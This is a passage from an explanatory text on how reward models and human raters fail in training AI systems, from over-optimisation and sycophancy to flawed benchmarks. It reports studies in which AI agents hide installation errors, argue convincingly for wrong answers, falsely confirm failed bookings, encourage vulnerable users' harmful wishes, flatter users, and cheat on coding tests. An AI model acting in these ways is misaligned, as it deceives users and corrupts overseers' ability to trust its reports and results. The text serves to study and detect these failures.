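If no other answer scores as highly, the user gets a wrong answer 63% of the time. This falls to about 10% with ten candidates and rises to over 99% with 500.

A standard accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. Only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs contain one of these answers, so a reward model that misjudged every such pair could still judge about 98% of all pairs correctly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that a model can be highly accurate on held-out preferences and still fail systematically on a subgroup of prompts.

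*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the same effect. A model writes one of three answers:

| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the rare, poor one slightly ahead of both. An answer picked at random has an average quality of 0.74. If the system picks the highest-scoring of four, average quality rises to 0.84, because the better common answer usually beats the other and the poor one seldom turns up. With more candidates, average quality falls, to slightly below the random level with 19 and to 0.47 with 100.

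*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this rise and fall, known as over-optimisation. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers replaced human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the smaller models while tracking its score from the gold model.

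They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as they differ. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score climbs until d reaches α/2β and is back at its starting level when d reaches α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores.

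The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because the gold model's scores defined the truth and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred. The decline therefore came from what the smaller models had failed to learn. Human labellers' systematic errors would be an additional problem that better learning would not remove, since a reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would also reward their shared mistakes.

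Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train the assistant directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimisation.

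### Which errors survive optimisation

Random error alone need not cause a decline. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model's score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high-scoring answers partly selects for lucky noise but still improves the true score on average. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to other kinds of noise. If very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields answers no better than average. If the errors are largest on bad answers, the selected answer can be worse than one picked at random, even when the noise is normally distributed.

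In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and recorded the highest gold score each one reached. The gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this law held exactly, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

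A repeat of the experiment with random errors that reversed 33.6% of the labels showed the same pattern, though a little less tightly. These errors were of a harmless kind. They were more likely when two answers were close in quality, and the better answer always had more than an even chance of winning, so every pair met the condition that labels be right more often than wrong. The result is encouraging for developers whose raters are careless, but not for those whose raters consistently prefer the wrong answer.

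Gui and colleagues also tested real reward models on tasks with verifiable answers, so checking the answers would catch faults inherited from human raters as well as faults in learning. Across 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, declines were rare and all occurred in code generation. That test had only 32 candidates per request, so it could easily miss rarer failures. In a separate mathematics test with 256 candidates, no reward model that saw both question and answer showed a clear decline. One that saw only the answers did best with four candidates and was six percentage points less accurate with 256. Developers should therefore test each system for over-optimisation at the amount of selection or training they plan to use.

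### When labellers see only part of the work

Labellers may also err because they can't see what happened. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained on judgments from people watching it in a flat image. It learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because the two movements looked the same on the screen.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this situation mathematically. In their model the rater sees only some of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better under that belief. Standard RLHF then rewards behaviour for how good it looks to the rater. The gap between looks and reality has two parts:

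apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

Suppose the behaviour that looks best to the rater looks better than the behaviour that really is best, but is worse. By the equation, the rater must either overestimate the first behaviour more than the second or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and they prove that at least one must occur. They assume that the rater always sees the same thing when the same events occur. They also assume unlimited labels from raters who are consistent given their beliefs, so neither more labels nor more careful raters would remove the problem.

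In one example of deceptive inflation, an AI agent has to install graphics software, and a rater judges its work from a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

An example with invented numbers shows how suppressing errors can get a higher rating than honesty. Suppose installation succeeds half the time, and the user values a success at 6, a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and a skipped installation at 0. To the user, an honest attempt is worth 0.5 on average, and an attempt with errors suppressed is worth 0. But if the rater thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means the installation was skipped, the rater values that log at −0.6. Suppressing errors then gets an average rating of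 2.7, compared with 0.5 for honesty. Honesty would get the higher rating only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. In Lang and colleagues' simulation of this task, the agent changed its behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

Overjustification happens when raters are too suspicious. In a second example, a successful installation prints no message by default, so the rater suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print a long log that the user would rather not read. Telling raters to be more suspicious may therefore reduce hidden failures but lead agents to print more of these logs.

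### Modelling what the labeller believed

If the developer knows what the rater believed, training can treat the rating as a judgement of the behaviour the rater thought they saw, rather than of what actually happened. A good rating for the robot hand would then show that the rater likes grasping, and training could reward real grasps. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of their installation tasks. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF found it in none.

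The failure and the lucky success both came from ambiguity that remains even when the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer can infer from the ratings only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with errors suppressed, and undervalues success without suppression enough to keep that average the same, would fit every rating and still encourage the agent to hide its failures.

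*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes people's beliefs in terms of features, because nobody forms beliefs about every step an AI agent takes. A code reviewer might care whether a program works, is simple, and has a security vulnerability. The paper assumes that the program's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the reviewer likes or dislikes it. The reviewer's rating is the same sum, calculated from the features the reviewer thinks the program has.

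Suppose the reviewer rates one vulnerable program and misses the flaw. The ratings then contain no information about vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours them fits as well as one that penalises them. Suppose the reviewer also rates a second vulnerable program and notices its flaw. If the reviewer gives it −4 and gives an otherwise identical program without the flaw 1, a vulnerability must be worth −5. The developer can apply that value to the first program too, even though the reviewer still thinks it is safe.

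This requirement is much weaker than needing most labels to be correct. The reviewer could miss most vulnerabilities, as long as the reviewer sometimes notices each kind of flaw and the developer knows when that happens. The second condition is hard to meet because a developer who knew which vulnerabilities the reviewer had missed would already have found them.

Lang and Forré propose using AI models to fill this gap. A capable model's internal representation of a program would supply the features. A second version of the model, adapted to think like the reviewer, would supply the features the reviewer believes are present. The developer would fit weights that predict the human ratings from the second version's features, then apply those weights to the first version's features. To create the second version, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, retraining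 it, or using an earlier, less capable copy.

The authors call this the most speculative part of the plan and have not tested it. The human-like version's internal representation, as well as its output, would have to leave out whatever the reviewer misses. The capable version would also have to represent every feature the reviewer cares about, including whether a difficult program is really safe. Imitating the reviewer is unnecessary in one simpler case, where raters err only because information is missing from what they see. The developer can then train the reward model on that same limited view and later apply it to the full record. The feedback must still be varied enough to determine how much each feature is worth.

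### Two answers that fit the same labels

Another approach is to ask the AI system what happened, as the user of the installation agent might ask whether the software works. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why it is hard to train a system to answer such questions truthfully.

Suppose developers train a reporter, a component that answers questions using what the AI system has represented internally, and people label its answers as right or wrong. One possible reporter translates the system's internal information into plain language, so if the system has represented that an installation failed, the reporter's answer is that it failed. Another predicts what a person reading the installation log would conclude and gives that answer. Wherever people understand the situation, the two reporters give identical answers, so training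 on the labels cannot favour either.

Adding harder cases makes matters worse if the labellers get them wrong. When a labeller draws a false conclusion from the log, training penalises the truthful reporter for contradicting the label and rewards the reporter that predicts human beliefs. Training only on cases that people are sure to understand removes this penalty, but both reporters then score perfectly. Which one training produces depends on how the system generalises to cases it was not trained on. Experiments with weaker supervisors and stronger models have begun to measure this.

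Random errors would not cause this trouble, because they contradict both reporters equally often and average out with more labels. But a capable model can learn to report what a person would believe, because that is a consistent rule. Lang and Forré mention one possible way round the labels, looking inside a model for patterns of activity that track whether a statement is true, but note that other researchers interpret findings of such patterns differently.

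### When to stop training on the labels

Labellers who all make the same mistake can produce high agreement, high accuracy on held-out labels and a rising reward, so a developer can't rely on these to show that the labels are fit to train on. Frequent disagreement isn't a reason to stop using the labels either, because careless labellers disagree often and their labels may still be usable if the developer collects enough of them.

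The developer needs correct answers from an independent source for at least a sample of items. These could come from calling the bank, testing the code, or planting messages whose origin the developer knows. The sample should cover each kind of item separately and include items on which the machine and all the labellers agree, because checking only disagreements would miss mistakes that the machine has learned from the labellers.

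The developer of a machine that sorts items should stop training it on the labels for a given kind of item if about half or more of those labels are wrong. Small samples are unreliable, so it is safer to stop unless a check clearly shows that fewer than half are wrong. With 100 checked items, the margin of error near one half is about ten percentage points, so the developer should continue only if no more than about 40 labels are wrong. The labels for other kinds of items can stay in use.

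When a machine produces answers, it may be tolerable for 40% of the labels on some kind of answer to be wrong if the errors are random, but not for 1% of answers to be bad ones that always win the top rating. A random check would need about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of including one of these. Checking the highest-scoring answers takes less work. Gui and colleagues' audit ranks many answers to each request by score and compares the correctness of the top few with the average. If the top answers are worse, the developer limits how many answers the machine chooses among, then confirms on separate data that the limit helps. An audit of 32 answers per request doesn't show that choosing among 1,000 is safe. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent warning sign is a fall in independently checked quality while the reward keeps rising, and training against that reward should stop at that point.

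A developer should also stop training, without needing to count errors, if it finds that a good outcome and a bad one look identical to the labeller. It then has to show the labeller more or get the verdict from another source. If the developer has no independent way to check a kind of item, it has no evidence that the labels for those items are safe to train on, and a model's high scores against them should not count as evidence. An email provider in that position could keep learning from reports about newsletters while excluding every "Not spam" click on a message whose sender claims to be a bank, until someone has checked who sent it.

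## Recognising a model that has learned to please its raters

If raters approve more of an assistant's answers as training goes on, but the share of correct answers stays flat or falls, the assistant has probably learned to please its raters. This is harder to notice than ordinary over-optimisation, in which only the reward model overrates bad answers and a person who reads them can still reject them. Here people overrate them too, so a developer who reads a few samples may be fooled, and has to measure correctness without relying on anyone's opinion of the answers.

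### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this pattern on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

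The researchers then trained both models with RLHF. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

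Human raters judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. These raters had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

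| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the reward model made for the reading task, raters ended up misjudging more than half of the answers, which is worse than chance. Such labels would be unsafe even for training a classifier.

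Carelessness among the raters doesn't explain the result. The researchers had turned away applicants who did badly in a trial or agreed with the model blindly. Raters also spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540 before) and tried slightly more test cases.

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The model's earlier attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% of the official tests.

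As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness. The models gave correct answers more often, and the raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What a re-examination left standing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) inspected the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and showed how faulty the reward was. During RLHF, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified more than 86% as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model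 gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before choosing an answer. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

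When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The fall in the original experiment therefore depended partly on the language model or how it was prompted. A rising reward with flat accuracy would still be a warning sign.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, since real raters with little time can't check a long text either. This is a fair defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, although the paper hadn't mentioned it. It doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lose most of the passage. A model that cannot find the right answer can raise its reward only by arguing better for a guess.

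Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with raters, so its human results still stand. Real people did accept more of these models' wrong answers after training. The programming result also stands for now. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but nobody has rerun the experiment without those limits. The study can no longer show that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default, and its figures are probably too high for a system without these faults.

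The corrected experiment also doesn't show that raters would be safe from being misled. Its model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and those errors may have been convincing. Suppose raters accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study. Out of 100 answers, they would accept about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 after it. Users would be slightly better off overall but would find each mistake harder to catch.

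*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri co-wrote, argues more broadly that vague concepts, fragile datasets and weak tests of cause often lead researchers studying deception and sycophancy to read too much into a model's behaviour.

### Behaviour aimed at users who are easily misled

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from paid raters' judgments. Carroll had earlier helped simulate training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

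Researchers had a safety-trained chatbot talk to users simulated by another language model. They treated especially good ratings as thumbs up and especially bad ones as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on them and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give bad feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage them from travelling. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

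The fourth setting resembled therapy. At first, every simulated user gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they used background notes to describe some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and others as independent. Only the gullible users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes and behaved properly with everyone else.

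The reward favours this behaviour because a chatbot that can tell gullible users from the other 98% can please both groups, while encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the 98%. Average figures hardly reveal the problem. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will probably see only a few with gullible users, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. The trained chatbots also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

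Adding safety examples to the chatbot's training improved its scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

The researchers simulated these users and designed some of them to reward harm. The background notes may also have made it easier to tell who was gullible than it would be in a real conversation. The study shows that this training can teach a model to single out a small group, but not how often commercial training does so.

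### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear rather than what is accurate. RLHF could produce it if raters prefer agreeable answers even when those answers are wrong. Sycophancy could also arise when the labels are good. Suppose users are right in most of the training examples and raters reward agreement only in those cases. A reward model that can't detect when a user is mistaken may still learn that agreement in general earns a high rating.

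More examples in which the user is mistaken would help if the reward model had learned too broad a rule, but not if the raters labelling those examples also preferred to hear that the user was right.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly people's choices favour agreement. An AI grader scored how far each answer in three sets of human preference data agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of paid raters' choices released by the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries.

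Raters therefore have at most a modest general preference for agreement, and much of it appears where the user is right. Cases where the user is wrong are more informative. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The paid raters favoured it by only 3.4, and the people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Because raters differ this much, a developer needs to check whether its own like flattery.

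The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test answers, so its mistakes could affect a gap as small as 1.5 points. Two other AI graders produced overall gaps in the same direction, with the smallest again in Community Alignment.

Replacing human raters with AI judges may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. They also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

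Information about the user had the largest effect. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation also increased it, even when it came from a different person, but a long stretch of unrelated analytical text lowered it slightly. This complicates efforts to improve an assistant by personalising it, as Chang and colleagues did with a spam filter. An assistant that adapts its answer about a medicine's safety to the user may also change the facts it gives.

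### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, showed what can happen when user feedback is part of both the reward and the test. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

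OpenAI published two accounts within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to the second, which gives more detail about the training, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

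OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It also saw some cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a general effect. The company called this an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

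Before release, OpenAI ran its standard test questions, had experts talk to the model and gave it to a small number of users. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. But none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the experts thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the model.

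The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. If the extra reward had taught the model to win approval by agreeing with people, it would have done well on these measures, so the favourable result could not show whether users liked the answers because they were better or because they were more flattering. The experts had no set of correct answers to work from either, but they were at least comparing the model with OpenAI's published rules for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

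OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials look good. It said it would give more weight to its experts' impressions and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. In its earlier account, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with advice that pleases at first and disappoints later, but users who never find out that an answer is false can stay satisfied with it for years.

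### The thumb and the spam button

A thumbs-up is as ambiguous as a spam report. But people know whether they want more mail from a shop, so they can report that accurately with a click. Someone who asks an assistant a question usually doesn't know the answer, so approving the response is more like deciding that a message really came from the bank.

Users also tend to give their approval before they see the consequences. A user may press thumbs up on a cheerful booking confirmation and discover only at the airport that there is no ticket. If the developer has already trained on that rating, the user's complaint comes too late to correct it, and the assistant may have learned to write more confirmations like the false one.

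### Plotting approval against correctness

To catch a model that has learned to please its raters before release, a developer can set aside questions with known answers and keep them out of the training data. At regular points during training, called checkpoints, the current model answers these questions and raters judge the answers under their usual conditions and time limits. The raters shouldn't know the correct answers, which checkpoint they are judging or, ideally, that they are taking part in a test. As in Wen and colleagues' study, no rater should judge the same question twice, since they may do better the second time.

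The developer then records how many answers are correct, how many the raters approve, and how many wrong answers they approve. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the raters approve. This table uses invented numbers for 1,000 answers at each checkpoint and assumes that the raters always approve 80% of the correct ones.

| Checkpoint (invented data) | Correct answers | Approved answers | Wrong answers approved | False acceptance rate |
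|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 600 | 120 of 400 | 30% |
| A | 700 | 650 | 90 of 300 | 30% |
| B | 700 | 710 | 150 of 300 | 50% |
| C | 650 | 765 | 245 of 350 | 70% |

Up to checkpoint A, approval rises because the model gives more correct answers. Between A and B, raters approve another 60 answers, all of them wrong. By C, the model is less accurate than it was at A, but approval is at its highest. A developer who looked only at approval would release C, although A is the best of the four.

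The developer needs to match each verdict with its answer and follow the changes over time, because comparing total approval with total correctness at a single checkpoint can miss the raters' errors. At the start, raters approve 600 answers and 600 answers are correct. These totals match even though the raters have approved 120 wrong answers and rejected 120 correct ones.

The false acceptance rate can also rise because the model has improved. Suppose the 400 wrong answers at the start consist of 200 obvious mistakes, of which raters accept 10%, and 200 subtle ones, of which they accept half. If training removes all the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else, the false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%, even though the model is no more misleading and raters approve fewer wrong answers (100 instead of 120). Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating false acceptances only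 on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. A developer can do the same for any two checkpoints, and should also plot the number of wrong answers that raters approve.

The test needs enough wrong answers to show a change. With 300 wrong answers at each checkpoint, a rise in false acceptances from 30% to 50% is about five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it is very unlikely to be luck. With only 30, the same rise is about 1.6 times the standard error and could easily be chance. As the model improves it makes fewer mistakes, so the developer has to add questions or choose harder ones to get enough wrong answers.

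A developer can test for sycophancy by asking each question three times: with no opinion from the user, with the user suggesting the correct answer, and with the user suggesting a wrong one. A sycophantic model will make more mistakes when the user suggests a wrong answer. The version with the correct suggestion is needed to detect a model that contradicts everybody, which would otherwise appear to have no problem.

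The developer should also plot results separately for different kinds of users, including people who seem trusting or dependent. Williams and colleagues' chatbot would have looked safe in a test that described every user as independent. If vulnerable people make up 2% of users, they should appear in far more than 2% of the test conversations, or there will be too few to measure.

If approval and false acceptances rise together while correctness does not improve, the developer should stop training on that reward, return to the last checkpoint at which correctness was still improving, and confirm the choice on new questions. Reusing the same questions to choose between many versions would gradually favour models that happen to do well on them.

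## Replacing opinions with outcomes that can be checked

A developer who has stopped training on raters' approval needs another training signal, and the most direct replacement is an outcome that a procedure can check without human opinion. Email providers have long used one. They and the companies that run block lists keep addresses, known as spam traps, that belong to nobody and that they have never given to anyone. They hide some of these in the code of web pages, where visitors won't see them but spammers' address-collecting programs will. Nobody can have asked for mail sent to a trap, so the provider can train its filter on that mail as spam without anyone reading it, even if the message is a forgery that would fool most readers.

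A trap can show only that mail is unsolicited, and sometimes it is wrong about that. If a customer mistypes an email address at a shop's checkout and the result happens to be a trap, the shop's receipt enters the training data as spam. Phishing written for one named employee will probably never reach a trap. Traps also supply no examples of legitimate mail, so the filter still needs users' clicks, or something similar, to provide those. A spammer who works out which addresses are traps can delete them from the list and keep mailing everyone else.

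### How a correct answer becomes a reward

DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made training on checkable outcomes widely known. An experimental version called R1-Zero received a mathematics problem, wrote out its reasoning and put its final answer in a marked place. A program compared that answer with a stored one. For programming problems, another program ran the model's code on prepared tests. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for using the required format. DeepSeek chose not to use a trained reward model because R1-Zero might learn to exploit it.

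The training procedure compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, two of them correct, and each correct attempt earns 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each attempt then gets a score

(reward − average) / standard deviation

which is +1.73 for the two correct attempts and −0.58 for the six wrong ones. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the correct attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

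During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had not first trained it on worked solutions, so the model had to find its own ways of reasoning. The program rewarded any that led to the right answer.

A rater judging the same attempts would have to follow pages of reasoning and could be fooled by a plausible mistake, while the program only has to compare each attempt's answer with the stored one. The person who wrote the stored answer had to get it right only once, with as much time and help as they needed.

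For some problems, people can check an answer without knowing it beforehand. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a collection of unsolved mathematical problems. Its *About FrontierMath* explains that the collection includes a problem only if a computer can verify a solution, so that people don't have to read an AI-written proof each time. On such problems, a model can surpass every human expert and still receive a correct reward.

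Developers now use the same approach, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on longer tasks in which a model edits files and runs programs, and the reward depends on a test at the end. Because only what is checked affects the reward, a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning. For general requests with no stored answer, DeepSeek went back to reward models trained on preferences when it built the final R1.

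### When the answer key is wrong

People still have to write the stored answers and the tests, and they make mistakes in these too. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems by expert mathematicians, is scored automatically. The model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point or none. Other mathematicians had reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI ordered second reviews of a random sample, the reviewers found errors in about 1 in 20.

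That estimate was far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the problems thoroughly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a new version on 12 June with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

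Epoch doesn't explain on its pages why the earlier reviewers missed so much, but one likely reason is the effort involved. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days, so a reviewer may be tempted to read the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently, and can then easily repeat the author's mistake.

A wrong stored answer is more damaging in a test than in training. If a third of the stored answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem would score only 67%. In training, the model will almost never produce an arbitrary wrong number, so all its attempts earn 0 and it learns nothing from that problem. But if the stored answer comes from a natural mistake that the model sometimes makes too, training rewards the mistake, as it does with a systematic error in labels.

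Tests for code can be wrong in more ways. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. The model is given a description of the bug and the existing code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Before OpenAI published the set in 2024, it had three software engineers review each candidate problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The review found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

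In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

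The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, and amounts to about 82 of the 500. Because OpenAI started from failures, it was likely to find tests that reject good programs and to overlook tests that accept bad ones. The organisers' review of the Enron mail was prompted only by disagreements, so it could similarly miss errors that caused none.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher then decided whether each flagged task was broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed all the flagged tasks. The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated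 that about 30% of the set was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This time the auditors found tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the models must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete programs that met a lenient test.

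AI systems' failures have become useful for finding such errors. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives the example of CORE-Bench, another test for AI agents, whose organisers had to raise Claude Opus 4.5's score after its answers exposed mistakes in the human-written grading.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A model may be able to pass even a sound check in an unintended way. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the measure uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

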